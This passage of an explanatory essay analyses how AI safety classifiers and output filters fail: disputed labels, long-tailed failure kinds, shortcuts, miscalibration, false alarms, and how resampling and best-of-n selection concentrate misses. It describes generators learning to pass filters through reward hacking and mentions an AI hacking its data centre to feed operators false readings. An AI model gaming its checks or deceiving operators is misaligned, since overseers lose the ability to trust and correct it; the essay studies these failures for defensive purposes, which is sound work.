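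| A second rater checks every report | 1,001,000 | 8.1 | 1 | 101 |
| Two raters for every output, a third for disagreements | 2,002,000 | 9.7 | 3 | 103 |

Checking each report a second time removes nearly all the random false reports and requires only about 1,000 more labels. But it can't recover a failure that the first rater missed, and finding more of those requires two people to read everything.

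None of these procedures corrects a misconception that all the raters share. Many people believe that thawed meat should never be refrozen, although it is safe to refreeze if it thawed in a fridge. If all the raters believe this, the third will agree with the first two. Shared blind spots are harder to notice because they produce no reports. If five of the ten real failures involve fried rice and no rater recognizes them, every procedure in the table will find at most five, and the filter will look twice as safe as it is.

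Redwood used the most thorough of these procedures for its test, but may still have overlooked some injuries. If all 391 disagreements came from one rater overlooking a real injury, and the raters' mistakes were independent, each rater would have overlooked about 9% of injuries, and about 19 injuries would have been overlooked by both. Adding 19 injuries to the 2,447 in the test would hardly change the base rate. But any of the 19 that the classifier also accepted would be an uncounted miss, and the test found only two or three misses in total.

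Wrong labels can also give developers an excuse to ignore real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, studied 15 benchmarks, or standard tests, on which language models already did well. Developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores stop rising, at around 90% to 95%, and to blame the remaining errors on bad questions. The researchers gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. In a sample of 300 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more.

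The developers were partly right, because bad questions explained more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks. But on most of the cleaned tests, none of the leading models of early 2025 got everything right, and some of the mistakes followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. As Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge, the cleaning method also can't find a bad question if every model gives the official answer.

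### Better labels, and their own errors

A narrower definition is the most direct way to reduce disagreement. Ziegler suggested testing against unmistakable injuries and training on a wider set, which would have removed most of the arguable misses from Redwood's results. The agreement about physical harm in *DisaBench* also suggests that people judge concrete harms more consistently than subtle ones. But a low failure rate under a narrow definition covers only the harms that the definition includes. If the cooking app's definition included only recipes that are certain to make someone ill, it would exclude the kidney-bean stew, which is dangerous only when the slow cooker stays too cool.

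Counting only blatant failures has the same drawback, and someone still has to decide what is blatant. Redwood at first didn't count a classifier's miss as a serious failure if the generator hadn't understood the injury either. In one example, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the completion reads, "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models continued the story as if Fil were fine, so the miss was excused. The team chose this rule because it cared more about systems that do harm on purpose than about accidents. It was unsure about the rule, partly because a cautious classifier ought to reject text it doesn't understand. The rule would make no sense for the cooking app, because a poisonous recipe is just as dangerous when the generator doesn't know that beans can be poisonous.

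Keeping "unsure" as a label avoids forcing people to guess. Redwood offered the option in training, but it was missing from the test because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company. The raters had to choose "Yes" or "No", and they labelled many borderline attacks "Yes". *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in South-East Asian languages and cultures, has a third label, "Sensitive", for items that most raters consider borderline or on which they reached no majority. Raters agree less on this label than on "Safe" or "Harmful".

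Developers who keep such a label can report two failure rates, one that counts the unsure cases and one that doesn't. If a million accepted outputs include 10 clear failures and 200 unsure ones, the failure rate is between 10 and 210 in a million. Reporting both rates is more honest than reporting a single figure, but collecting more labels won't narrow the range, because most of it comes from ambiguity in the definition of failure.

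Developers can also write detailed rules and have a language model use them to label existing examples or write new ones. Some train classifiers this way from a written constitution. A model can label far more examples than people can, without the errors that boredom causes. But written rules have gaps. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. Ten people would interpret that rule in different ways, and their disagreement would alert the developer to the gap. A single model may interpret it the same way nearly every time, producing a systematic error in the labels. Examples written by a model may also fail to match their intended labels, which is why Redwood had people check GPT-3's paraphrases.

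Language models can also grade test responses. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and used automated grading to check whether responses followed them. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the graders scored an updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant, compared with 27% for the previous version. Such a large change probably reflects a real improvement. But the score only measures compliance with OpenAI's guides, and the company's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the responses they reviewed.

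A grader is also of limited use if it misses the same failures as the classifier. Ziegler told Filan, in discussing automated attacks on the injury filter, that if Redwood had had another model that could reliably tell whether a text still contained an injury, it should have used that model as the classifier. A grader can still help if it is more accurate than the classifier but too slow or expensive to run on every output.

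Developers have to compare a grader with people to find out how accurate it is. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Google's Gemini model graded the same 1,050 exchanges as the two human raters. It agreed with the first person 95.4% of the time, more often than the two people agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model is as good as a human rater, because its error counts depend on which person was right. The published totals imply that, if the first person was right, Gemini wrongly flagged 25 exchanges and missed 23 harmful ones. If the second person was right, it wrongly flagged 69 and missed 9.

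## Training the classifier on labelled examples

Even when every label is right, ordinary training does little about the rarest failures. Developers usually start from a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. They adjust its parameters to bring its scores closer to the labels, and the mismatch on each example is called the loss. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, and common cases make up nearly all of that average.

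The usual loss is −ln s for an unsafe recipe with score s, and −ln(1 − s) for a safe one. Suppose the cooking app has 100,000 labelled recipes, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and only one of the unsafe recipes is a kidney-bean stew. If the classifier gives the stew a score of 0.001, its loss is 6.9, which adds about 0.00007 to the average. Lowering the score of every safe recipe by 0.00007 would improve the average about as much, but users wouldn't notice.

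A large model has enough parameters to do both and may simply memorise the stew. But one example doesn't show whether the danger lies in the beans, the slow cooker or the lack of boiling, so the classifier may still accept the next stew like it.

### Too few failures, and too few of each kind

At a base rate of 1%, only 1,000 of the app's 100,000 labelled recipes are unsafe, a problem called class imbalance. Developers can compensate by repeating the unsafe examples, as Redwood did, or by giving them more weight in the average loss. For an ideal classifier, counting each unsafe recipe five times multiplies the odds it assigns to "unsafe" by five. This raises every score but leaves their order unchanged, so lowering the threshold would have the same effect. Real classifiers may benefit more, but repeating examples doesn't add new kinds of failure to the training data.

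A dataset can also contain many failures but very few of some kinds. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) built a dataset of 15,869 safe texts and the same number of unsafe ones. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite posts about mental health and choose which harm to add. It produced 8,331 texts about suicide and self-harm, but only 30 about planning crimes. They then trained a small model on the data, but tested it only on the three categories with enough examples for a stable result.

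A kind of failure that is absent from the data contributes nothing to the loss. Suppose none of the labelled recipes is for a six-month-old's fruit purée containing honey, which can give a baby botulism. The classifier might still reject such a recipe because of something it learned elsewhere, but if it accepts the recipe, nothing in training corrects the mistake.

### How much more data it would take

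A learning curve shows how a classifier's error falls as its training set grows. The error is often roughly proportional to n^(−b) over a wide range of sizes, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. Cutting the error by a factor of ten then takes 10^(1/b) times as much data.

The cooking app must cut its miss rate 10,000-fold to reach one failure in a billion outputs. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed starting set of 50,000 labels.

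| Exponent | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a 10,000-fold cut | Labels the app would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 times | 10,000 times | 500 million |
| −0.5 | 100 times | 100 million times | 5 trillion |
| −0.3 | about 2,150 times | about 22 trillion times | about 10¹⁸ |

Measured exponents tend to be at the bottom of this range or below it. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on increasingly large portions of several datasets and looked for the best model size at each step. The exponents mostly fell between −0.07 and −0.35. For speech recognition the exponent was −0.299, so cutting the error tenfold would take about 2,200 times the data. For translation it was −0.128, which implies 65 million times the data. Better model designs lowered the error at every amount of data but didn't make it fall faster as the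 data grew.

These exponents describe average error on ordinary tasks, and a filter's miss rate could fall faster. In the same study, an image classifier's error fell with an exponent of −0.309 when only its first guess counted, but −0.488 when any of its top five guesses could be right. A strict threshold similarly makes it easier to catch an unsafe recipe, since the recipe needs only a slightly raised score. The 10¹⁸ figure is therefore not a reliable forecast, but it shows how little a developer gains by doubling the data.

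In theory, a classifier's error can fall as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if some rule it can learn makes no mistakes. A rule that errs on a share ε of cases has only a (1 − ε)ⁿ chance of classifying all n examples correctly. That chance is tiny unless ε is around 1/n or smaller, so the examples quickly eliminate bad rules. If even the best rule makes some mistakes, a single mistake no longer disqualifies a rule. Developers then have to compare measured error rates, whose chance variation shrinks only as 1/√n. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives formulas for both rates and those in between.

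The cooking app probably can't rely on a perfect rule, because the same bean stew may be dangerous in one slow cooker and harmless in another, and the recipe doesn't say which the user owns. A perfect rule is more likely to exist for obvious injuries in stories. Christiano's hope for many nines of reliability on that task depends on a nearly perfect rule existing and on training being able to find it.

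Those two rates are guaranteed for every possible mix of data, but on a particular mix the error may eventually fall faster. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet et al., 2020) proved that when a perfect rule exists, the fastest achievable fall in error is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the set of rules the classifier chooses from. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) dropped the assumption of a perfect rule. The error beyond the best rule's then falls exponentially or nearly so, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly. The constants in these results depend on the data, so a developer can't use the results to predict when a fast decline will begin.

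### The long tail of failure kinds

One explanation for the slow curves is that data contain a few common kinds of item and a great many rare ones. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied the simplest learner that could show the effect. It memorises the label of every kind it has seen and fails on every new one. If kind i makes up a share θᵢ of the data, its chance of failing after n examples is

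Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

because a kind causes a failure only if it was absent n times and then turns up. With m equally common kinds, this falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). With a long tail, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), it falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). A value of 0.43 for a gives the exponent of −0.3 in the table. After n examples, most of the remaining errors come from kinds with a frequency of around 1/n, and in a long tail there are always more of those.

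Novikov derives the same formula but warns that a slow learning curve doesn't prove that the failures have a long tail, because other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives separate evidence that real data has long tails, citing image collections in which a few object types, and a few views of each object, account for most of the pictures. Feldman argues that a classifier may do badly on a kind of example until it has seen at least one. In his numerical illustration, with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. Because nobody can tell from a single sample whether its kind will come up again soon or practically never, a classifier has to memorise all of these samples to get close to the best possible accuracy. Methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing the model, therefore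 reduce accuracy most on rare kinds. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and language support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical datasets.

Developers can estimate how much of the tail they haven't seen from the failures they have. Suppose the cooking app's team sorts its 1,000 unsafe recipes by kind:

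| How often the kind appears | Number of kinds | Number of recipes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 times | 12 | 900 |
| 3 times | 10 | 30 |
| Twice | 20 | 40 |
| Once | 30 | 30 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure is of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of failures. Here that is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. (Dividing by the 72 kinds instead would give 42%, which is far too high.)

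This works because any one of the 1,000 recipes can be treated as the next to arrive. It would be of a new kind only if no other recipe shared its kind, which is true of 30 of them. In Hutter's notation, the expected number of kinds seen once in n failures is Σ nθᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the chance that the nth failure is of a new kind.

If the classifier misses every failure of an unseen kind, it will miss about 3% of all failures even if it catches all the others. Real classifiers do better than Hutter's learner because they can recognise a new failure by its resemblance to old ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can even help with new combinations of their features. But if the app's classifier caught nine in ten failures of unseen kinds, it would still miss 0.3% of all failures, three times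 its target of 0.1%.

The estimate has two weaknesses. It requires failures drawn at random from the mix in question, which rules out most of Redwood's training data because the team had deliberately searched for violent passages. It also depends on how finely someone divides failures into kinds, and Feldman notes that the groupings that matter to a classifier needn't match any category a person would name.

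### Shortcuts

A classifier can also score well on its training data by relying on a shortcut, a feature that tracks the label in that data but not in general. If the app's developers found most of their unsafe examples by searching for recipes with chicken in them, the classifier could remove much of its loss by giving chicken recipes higher scores. It would then reject safe roast chicken recipes and give too little weight to the rice. Once a shortcut gets most examples right, little loss remains to push the classifier towards the real cause of the danger.

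Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that the labels in public safety datasets can often be predicted from the words alone. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and on some of these datasets a probe came close to its best possible score after 32 labels. So they built harder data from pairs of texts, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in as few words as possible. For example, one request asks which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and its harmless counterpart asks about stage money. When a word kept appearing on only one side, they used it on the other side in later pairs.

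Shortcuts cause false alarms as well as misses. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested classifiers on harmless prompts full of words that usually signal harm, because a classifier that relies on such words will reject them. Its own classifier wrongly flagged 4% of them. Such tests are useful because these false alarms are easy to find, unlike the matching misses, which are harmful texts with none of the usual words to search for.

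The injury filter may have learned a shortcut from the attacks used to train it. In the training data, 79% of the tool-assisted rewrites were labelled injurious, a far higher share than among ordinary snippets, so resemblance to a rewrite was good evidence of an injury. dmz suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the attacks and flagging any text that had them more readily. That would make the same attacks harder to repeat without making the classifier any better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

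### Failures of understanding and failures of training

A classifier may accept the honey purée through a failure of understanding, because it has no information about the danger of honey to babies. It may also accept it through a failure of training, in which the language model it was built from learned about the danger from many texts, but training on the labels never connected that knowledge to the score. More labels or better-chosen ones may fix a failure of training, but they are an inefficient way to teach a model facts or reading skills it lacks.

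When a classifier gives an implied injury a low score, it can be hard to tell whether it failed to infer the injury or inferred it and still scored it low. In a Redwood example that dmz considered typical of the contractors' attacks, a character struggles to cut someone's throat, and her companion remarks that she made hard work of it. She replies that he had made it look easy the day before, and a reader has to infer that he had killed someone too.

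*Redwood Research's current project* describes a rough test of whether a model understands a passage, in which a language model continues the story. After the line about a gunshot having the effect "you'd expect", the generator carried on as if someone had been hurt. This suggests that even a fairly small model could follow the passage, and that the problem was in the classifier's training. Only the largest version of GPT-3 correctly continued the story with the deadly spells aimed at Fil, so the problem in that case was probably a lack of understanding. The test is indirect, though, because the generator and the classifier were different models.

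In dmz's view, this was a flaw in the choice of task. The classifier could fail "by accident" whenever it misread a scene, and a bigger model might have improved the results without teaching the team much about making AI systems behave as intended. The catastrophes that worried the team most require competence, such as an AI system hacking into its own data centre and feeding the operators false readings. A system capable of this must be able to recognise what it is doing, so with the right incentives it should be able to refrain. The team suggested a closer analogue, in which only vividly described injuries would count as failures and the final product would be a generator trained to avoid them. A model too weak to write such descriptions would then almost never fail.

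This argument is more reassuring about a generator than about a separate classifier that checks its outputs. A generator that can recognize the harm it is doing has the information it needs to stop. But the classifier may be a smaller, cheaper model, and can still fail by accident on an output that the generator produced competently.

### What a larger model changes

If many misses come from poor understanding, a larger classifier should help, and it could also need fewer labels. Pinzuti and colleagues found some support for this when they asked Llama models to name the type of harm in a text without giving them any labelled examples. On texts about planning crimes, a category with only 30 examples, the 1-billion-parameter model was never right, the 8-billion model was right 47% of the time, and the 70-billion model was right 84% of the time. But on sexual content, the 70-billion model did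 worse than the 8-billion one. These figures come from single runs on small samples.

Training on labelled examples narrowed the gap between the small and large models in categories that had enough labels. On the three categories with the most labels, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 86% after training, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter model with a few examples in its prompt (84%).

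Larger safety classifiers don't always perform better than smaller ones. Within one family, *TRACE* (2026) found that a larger underlying model consistently improved detection, but *Poly-Guard* (2025) found exceptions, including a 3-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian that beat the 5-billion one. Size is an even weaker predictor of performance across families. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its 0.3-billion-parameter classifier outperformed several with 8 to 27 billion. In *Exstill* (2026), the 12-billion Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below a classifier a third of its size on English text. Both results come from developers' tests that include their own products. Families also differ in their training data and in what they count as harmful, so these results mostly show that size can't make up for poorly matched data.

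The Qwen3Guard family comes in three sizes, which makes for a fairer comparison. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives these average F1 scores for its strict setting, which treats controversial cases as unsafe:

| Parameters | Users' prompts | Models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 79.3 | 77.3 |
| 4 billion | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| 8 billion | 85.7 | 78.5 |

A model 13 times larger closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score on prompts but improved almost not at all on responses, which are what an output filter has to judge. Disputed labels may explain some of the remaining gap, because no classifier can match them reliably.

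Wu and Wei measured the effect of size more systematically, with probes on 20 models and up to a million labels for each. Their error measure is the chance that a randomly chosen good example scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. On a test of telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each model size had an error floor that more labels couldn't lower. Their fitted formula puts the error of a 7-billion-parameter model at 0.144 with 10,000 labels, 0.103 with 100,000 and 0.098 with a million, and labels beyond that would barely reduce it.

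In that family of models, Qwen2.5, the error floor fell as size to the power −0.22, so a tenfold cut would take about 35,000 times as many parameters. The floor fell much faster for the newer Qwen3.5 models, by 24% with each doubling in size, compared with 14% for Qwen2.5. At 24% per doubling, a tenfold cut would take a model about 340 times larger. The largest Qwen3.5 model tested has 9 billion parameters, so that would mean about 3 trillion, which is at least conceivable. A 10,000-fold cut would take a model about 13 billion times larger.

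Those extrapolations go far beyond the data. The measure also averages over all possible thresholds, so it isn't a miss rate. A filter operates at one very strict threshold, where the misses depend on the few bad examples with the lowest scores. Two classifiers with the same average error can have very different miss rates at that threshold.

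## Setting the threshold and filtering the outputs

Lowering a filter's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The invented figures below show this tradeoff for one million of the cooking app's recipes, of which 10,000 are unsafe.

| Threshold | Unsafe recipes accepted | Safe recipes rejected | Failures per billion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.5% | 203,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 10,600 |
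| 0.01 | 4 | 25% | 5,400 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 70% | 10,100 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 97% | 101,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 discards about 230 safe recipes for each additional unsafe one caught. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 discards 33,000 for each. The next step discards 445,500 safe recipes to catch one more unsafe recipe, and the last step catches no more.

The three remaining recipes might be for fried rice left out overnight. If the raters approved such recipes, the classifier may score them at 0.00005, the same as buttered toast. No threshold would then separate the two, so the app could block the rice recipes only by rejecting nearly everything.

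Lowering the threshold below 0.01 increases the share of served recipes that are unsafe. A lower threshold reduces that share only if the recipes it newly rejects are unsafe more often than the ones it still accepts.

### When a score of 0.1% doesn't mean 0.1%

If the classifier were calibrated, we could read its score as a probability and set the threshold at whatever risk seems tolerable. Calibration means that one in 1,000 of the recipes with a score of 0.1% is unsafe, and likewise for every other score.

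Redwood's early demonstration rejected anything its classifier gave more than a 10% risk of injury. *Redwood Research's current project* calls that classifier "extremely uncalibrated" and puts the true risk at that score much lower. The training data probably contributed to the overestimate, since it contained far more injuries than ordinary stories do. Underestimates are more dangerous. A later version gave a 0.10% chance of injury to the passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies.

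*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine safety classifiers on 12 public datasets. It grouped each classifier's predictions by confidence and compared that confidence with the share that were correct. Even the best classifiers had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' responses. Several assigned more than 90% confidence to most of their predictions, which was more than their accuracy justified.

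The gap also depended on which model had written the text. For Llama Guard 2, it was 5.8 points on responses from Qwen and 39.4 points on responses from Zephyr. A developer who replaces the model that generates the text may therefore need a new threshold, even if the classifier stays the same.

These averages give little information about the extreme scores that matter to a strict filter. If a researcher sorts predictions into ten equal bands of confidence, a recipe scored as 95% likely to be safe falls in the same band as one scored at 99.99%. The average could then hide a large error at the higher score.

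Developers can correct some miscalibration after training with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind every score by a constant chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. A constant above 1 pulls overconfident scores back towards 50%. Liu and colleagues found the method useful for classifying responses. But it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so developers still face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

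It is safer to choose a threshold by the misses and false alarms it produces on labelled data than to take the score at face value, but checking a very strict threshold takes a lot of data.

### How many false alarms a developer can afford

The acceptable false alarm rate depends mostly on what happens after a rejection. In story writing, the system generates another completion. If it rejects a share q of completions, it needs 1/(1 − q) attempts on average, so rejecting a quarter of them takes only a third more computing.

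In practice, filtering takes somewhat more compute. Ziegler and colleagues found that their classifiers rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50% to 60% of the completions proposed while the filter was running, because violent prompts need many attempts. That means generating 2 to 2.5 completions for each one accepted, which still takes little compute when a completion is one sentence.

Retrying doesn't help when the filter checks users' requests, because the system can't swap a request for another one, so each false alarm means refusing an acceptable request. Some users are also refused more often than others. A person who bottles vegetables and often asks how to prevent botulism may be refused repeatedly, while someone who only wants cake recipes never notices the filter.

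The false alarms in a public service can also vastly outnumber the real catches. Suppose one request in 100,000 is bad, and a classifier catches 99% of bad requests while wrongly flagging 1% of good ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are bad and 9,999,900 are good. The classifier flags 99 of the bad ones and 99,999 of the good ones, so the share of flagged requests that are truly bad is

99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

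The classifier refuses about 1,000 harmless requests for every bad one it stops. This is the base-rate problem, and catching more bad requests barely changes it. Even if the classifier caught every bad request, about 99.9% of its flags would still be false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

The same classifier would cause few problems in a story generator that wrote something bad once in 100,000 completions. It would discard about 1% of completions, nearly all of them harmless, and the system would write replacements. If the developer of the public service sent flagged requests to human reviewers instead of refusing them, the reviewers would have to read about 100,000 requests to find 99 bad ones.

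### Sampling until something passes

Retrying has a less obvious cost, because it concentrates the classifier's misses on the most dangerous prompts. Suppose a story breaks off with a sword swinging at someone's neck, and 99% of the generator's completions describe an injury. The filter has a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 25%, close to those of Redwood's filter. Each attempt has three possible results:

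- The completion is injurious and the filter accepts it, with probability 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099.
- The completion is harmless and the filter accepts it, with probability 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075.
- The filter rejects the completion, with probability 0.99151, and the system tries again with the same odds.

Since a rejection only postpones the result, the chance that the completion finally accepted is injurious is

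0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.0075) ≈ 11.7%

The filter cuts injuries from 99% to 11.7%, a large improvement but far less than the thousandfold cut you might expect from a miss rate of 0.1%. Harmless completions to this prompt are so rare that the harmful ones it misses make up a noticeable share of the outputs that pass.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for systems that generate several answers and submit one that a check accepts. If the check accepts a given attempt with probability s, the chance of submitting a wrong answer within N attempts is

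(share of accepted answers that are wrong) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

More attempts raise the chance that something passes, but they don't change the first factor. With few attempts, the check seems nearly perfect because it rarely accepts anything on a hard prompt. On the sword prompt, s is 0.00849, so 100 attempts produce an injury 6.7% of the time, a harmless completion 51% of the time, and nothing otherwise.

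An overall average can hide this. According to *Redwood Research's current project*, fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is like the sword prompt, and one in 1,000 completions to the other prompts is injurious. A tester who draws one completion for each prompt and checks the accepted ones will measure a failure rate of about 2.7 in a million, because hardly any completions to the sword-like prompts are accepted.

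With unlimited retries, the failure rate is 118 in a million, or 44 times higher, and 99% of the failures come from one prompt in 1,000. Ziegler and colleagues weighted their estimates, which corrects the average. But even a correct average of one failure in 8,500 understates the risk for someone who enters the sword prompt, who has more than a one in nine chance of getting a completion that describes an injury.

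This calculation assumes that the classifier has the same miss rate on every prompt and that its errors on different completions are independent. Real classifiers may do better on obvious violence, or may repeatedly accept the same subtle mistake.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They had language models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much more thorough set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks in a few tries and the later attempts were on hard tasks. The paper calls these wrong programs "false positives" because they passed the tests, but they are misses in the sense used here. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed by luck, so some could not match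 a single attempt by a stronger model, however many attempts they made.

### Knowing when to stop

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and, once the limit is reached, give a fixed reply that people have checked in advance. A story generator could end the scene with a stock sentence, and the cooking app could suggest a recipe known to be safe. The table shows this approach applied to the same mix of prompts.

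| Attempts allowed | Ordinary prompts that get the fixed reply | Sword prompts that get an injury | Failures per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.10% | 2 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.29% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.49% | 6 |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.95% | 11 |
| 100 | almost none | 6.7% | 68 |
| No limit | none | 11.7% | 118 |

With a limit of five, failures are 19 times rarer than with no limit, and only one ordinary prompt in 1,000 gets the fixed reply. Redwood's limit of 100 gives up much of this benefit. The fixed reply mostly affects people who write fight scenes, since about 96% of sword prompts would get it. The limit also has to cover repeated submissions, because someone who enters the same prompt 20 times otherwise gets 100 attempts.

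The best limit on attempts depends on how much worse a failure is than no answer. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

A developer can also make the filter stricter after each rejection, as *Redwood Research's current project* suggests. If the classifier has rejected 99 completions and accepts the hundredth, that acceptance is more likely than usual to be a mistake. In the mix above, a completion accepted on the first attempt is injurious 2.7 times in a million, compared with 0.13% of the time after five rejections and 10.7% after ten. Using this information only requires counting the rejections.

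But a lower threshold raises the false alarm rate on prompts where the filter already rejects almost everything, so many of those prompts will still end with the fixed reply. It also catches only the misses that scored just below the original threshold. If an output describing an injury scores as low as the most peaceful sentence in the story, a stricter filter only removes more of the harmless outputs that could have been chosen instead.

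### Generators that learn to pass the filter

Resampling takes the first output that passes. Many systems instead choose the output with the best score, or train the generator to produce outputs that score well. Redwood planned to do such training in the second step of its project, using its classifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generator to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. This training gives an injury that the classifier misses the same reward as a harmless sentence. If the missed injuries are easier to write or make better stories, the generator may learn to write more of them, which would raise the miss rate even though the classifier hasn't changed.

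Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of outputs to score how good an output is. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the gold score first rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly on an imperfect score must make the real results worse.

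More labels help surprisingly little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the original generator and the optimised one. They found that the amount of optimisation a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, so doubling that amount requires squaring the number of comparisons. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model instead of people.

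Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem because selection depends on the highest scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. An output can score that high because it is excellent or because the scorer made a large error. In their model, taking more candidates keeps helping if the errors follow a normal distribution, but if very large errors are common enough, the winner becomes no better than a random pick as candidates are added. On real data, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation.

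In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested a setup closer to a deployed filter. For each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, they generated 256 responses, discarded those that the classifier Llama Guard 3 rejected, and kept the remaining response with the highest reward. A second safety classifier judged whether that response was unsafe.

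With one reward model, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with a single candidate to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%. With 256 candidates, only 1.6% of the choices were unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. In the other unsafe cases, a safe response had passed, but the reward model ranked an unsafe one higher. The filter's miss rate can't predict this because it doesn't measure how highly the reward model scores the misses.

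In the worst case, choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can make almost every chosen output unsafe. In an artificial example by Wachi and colleagues, 1% of outputs were unsafe but passed the filter, and the reward model's errors were larger on those than on safe ones. The unsafe share of the chosen outputs rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. In general, if one output in a million is unsafe, passes the filter and gets a higher reward score than any other, a search through a million candidates will select it about 63% of the time.

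A developer can cap the number of candidates, as Gui and colleagues suggest, using labelled examples to find where the real results start to decline. The developer can also choose less aggressively among accepted outputs. Wachi and colleagues proved that one such method limits how much selection can raise the unsafe share, however many candidates there are. Both options give up some quality, and neither catches the unsafe outputs that the filter missed. The less aggressive method isn't always safer. With the second reward model, it chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-scoring response.

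Training the generator against the classifier also makes the classifier a less reliable measure of progress. *Redwood Research's current project* predicted that the project's second step would be easier to evaluate than the first, because checking an output with a classifier costs far less than asking a person. But that check only measures whether the generator has learned to satisfy the classifier. Fresh human labels on the trained generator's outputs are needed to tell whether it has stopped writing injuries or has started writing ones that the classifier misses.

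## Measuring a very low failure rate

A test that finds no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit is often higher than people expect. Suppose the cooking app's developers label 3,000 recipes that passed the filter and find no unsafe ones. If one in 3,000 of the recipes that pass were unsafe, the developers would still find none 37% of the time. If two in 3,000 were unsafe, they would find none 14% of the time.

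If each output fails independently with probability r, the chance that n outputs contain no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is about 3. So after n outputs without a failure, the developers can say with 95% confidence that

r < 3/n

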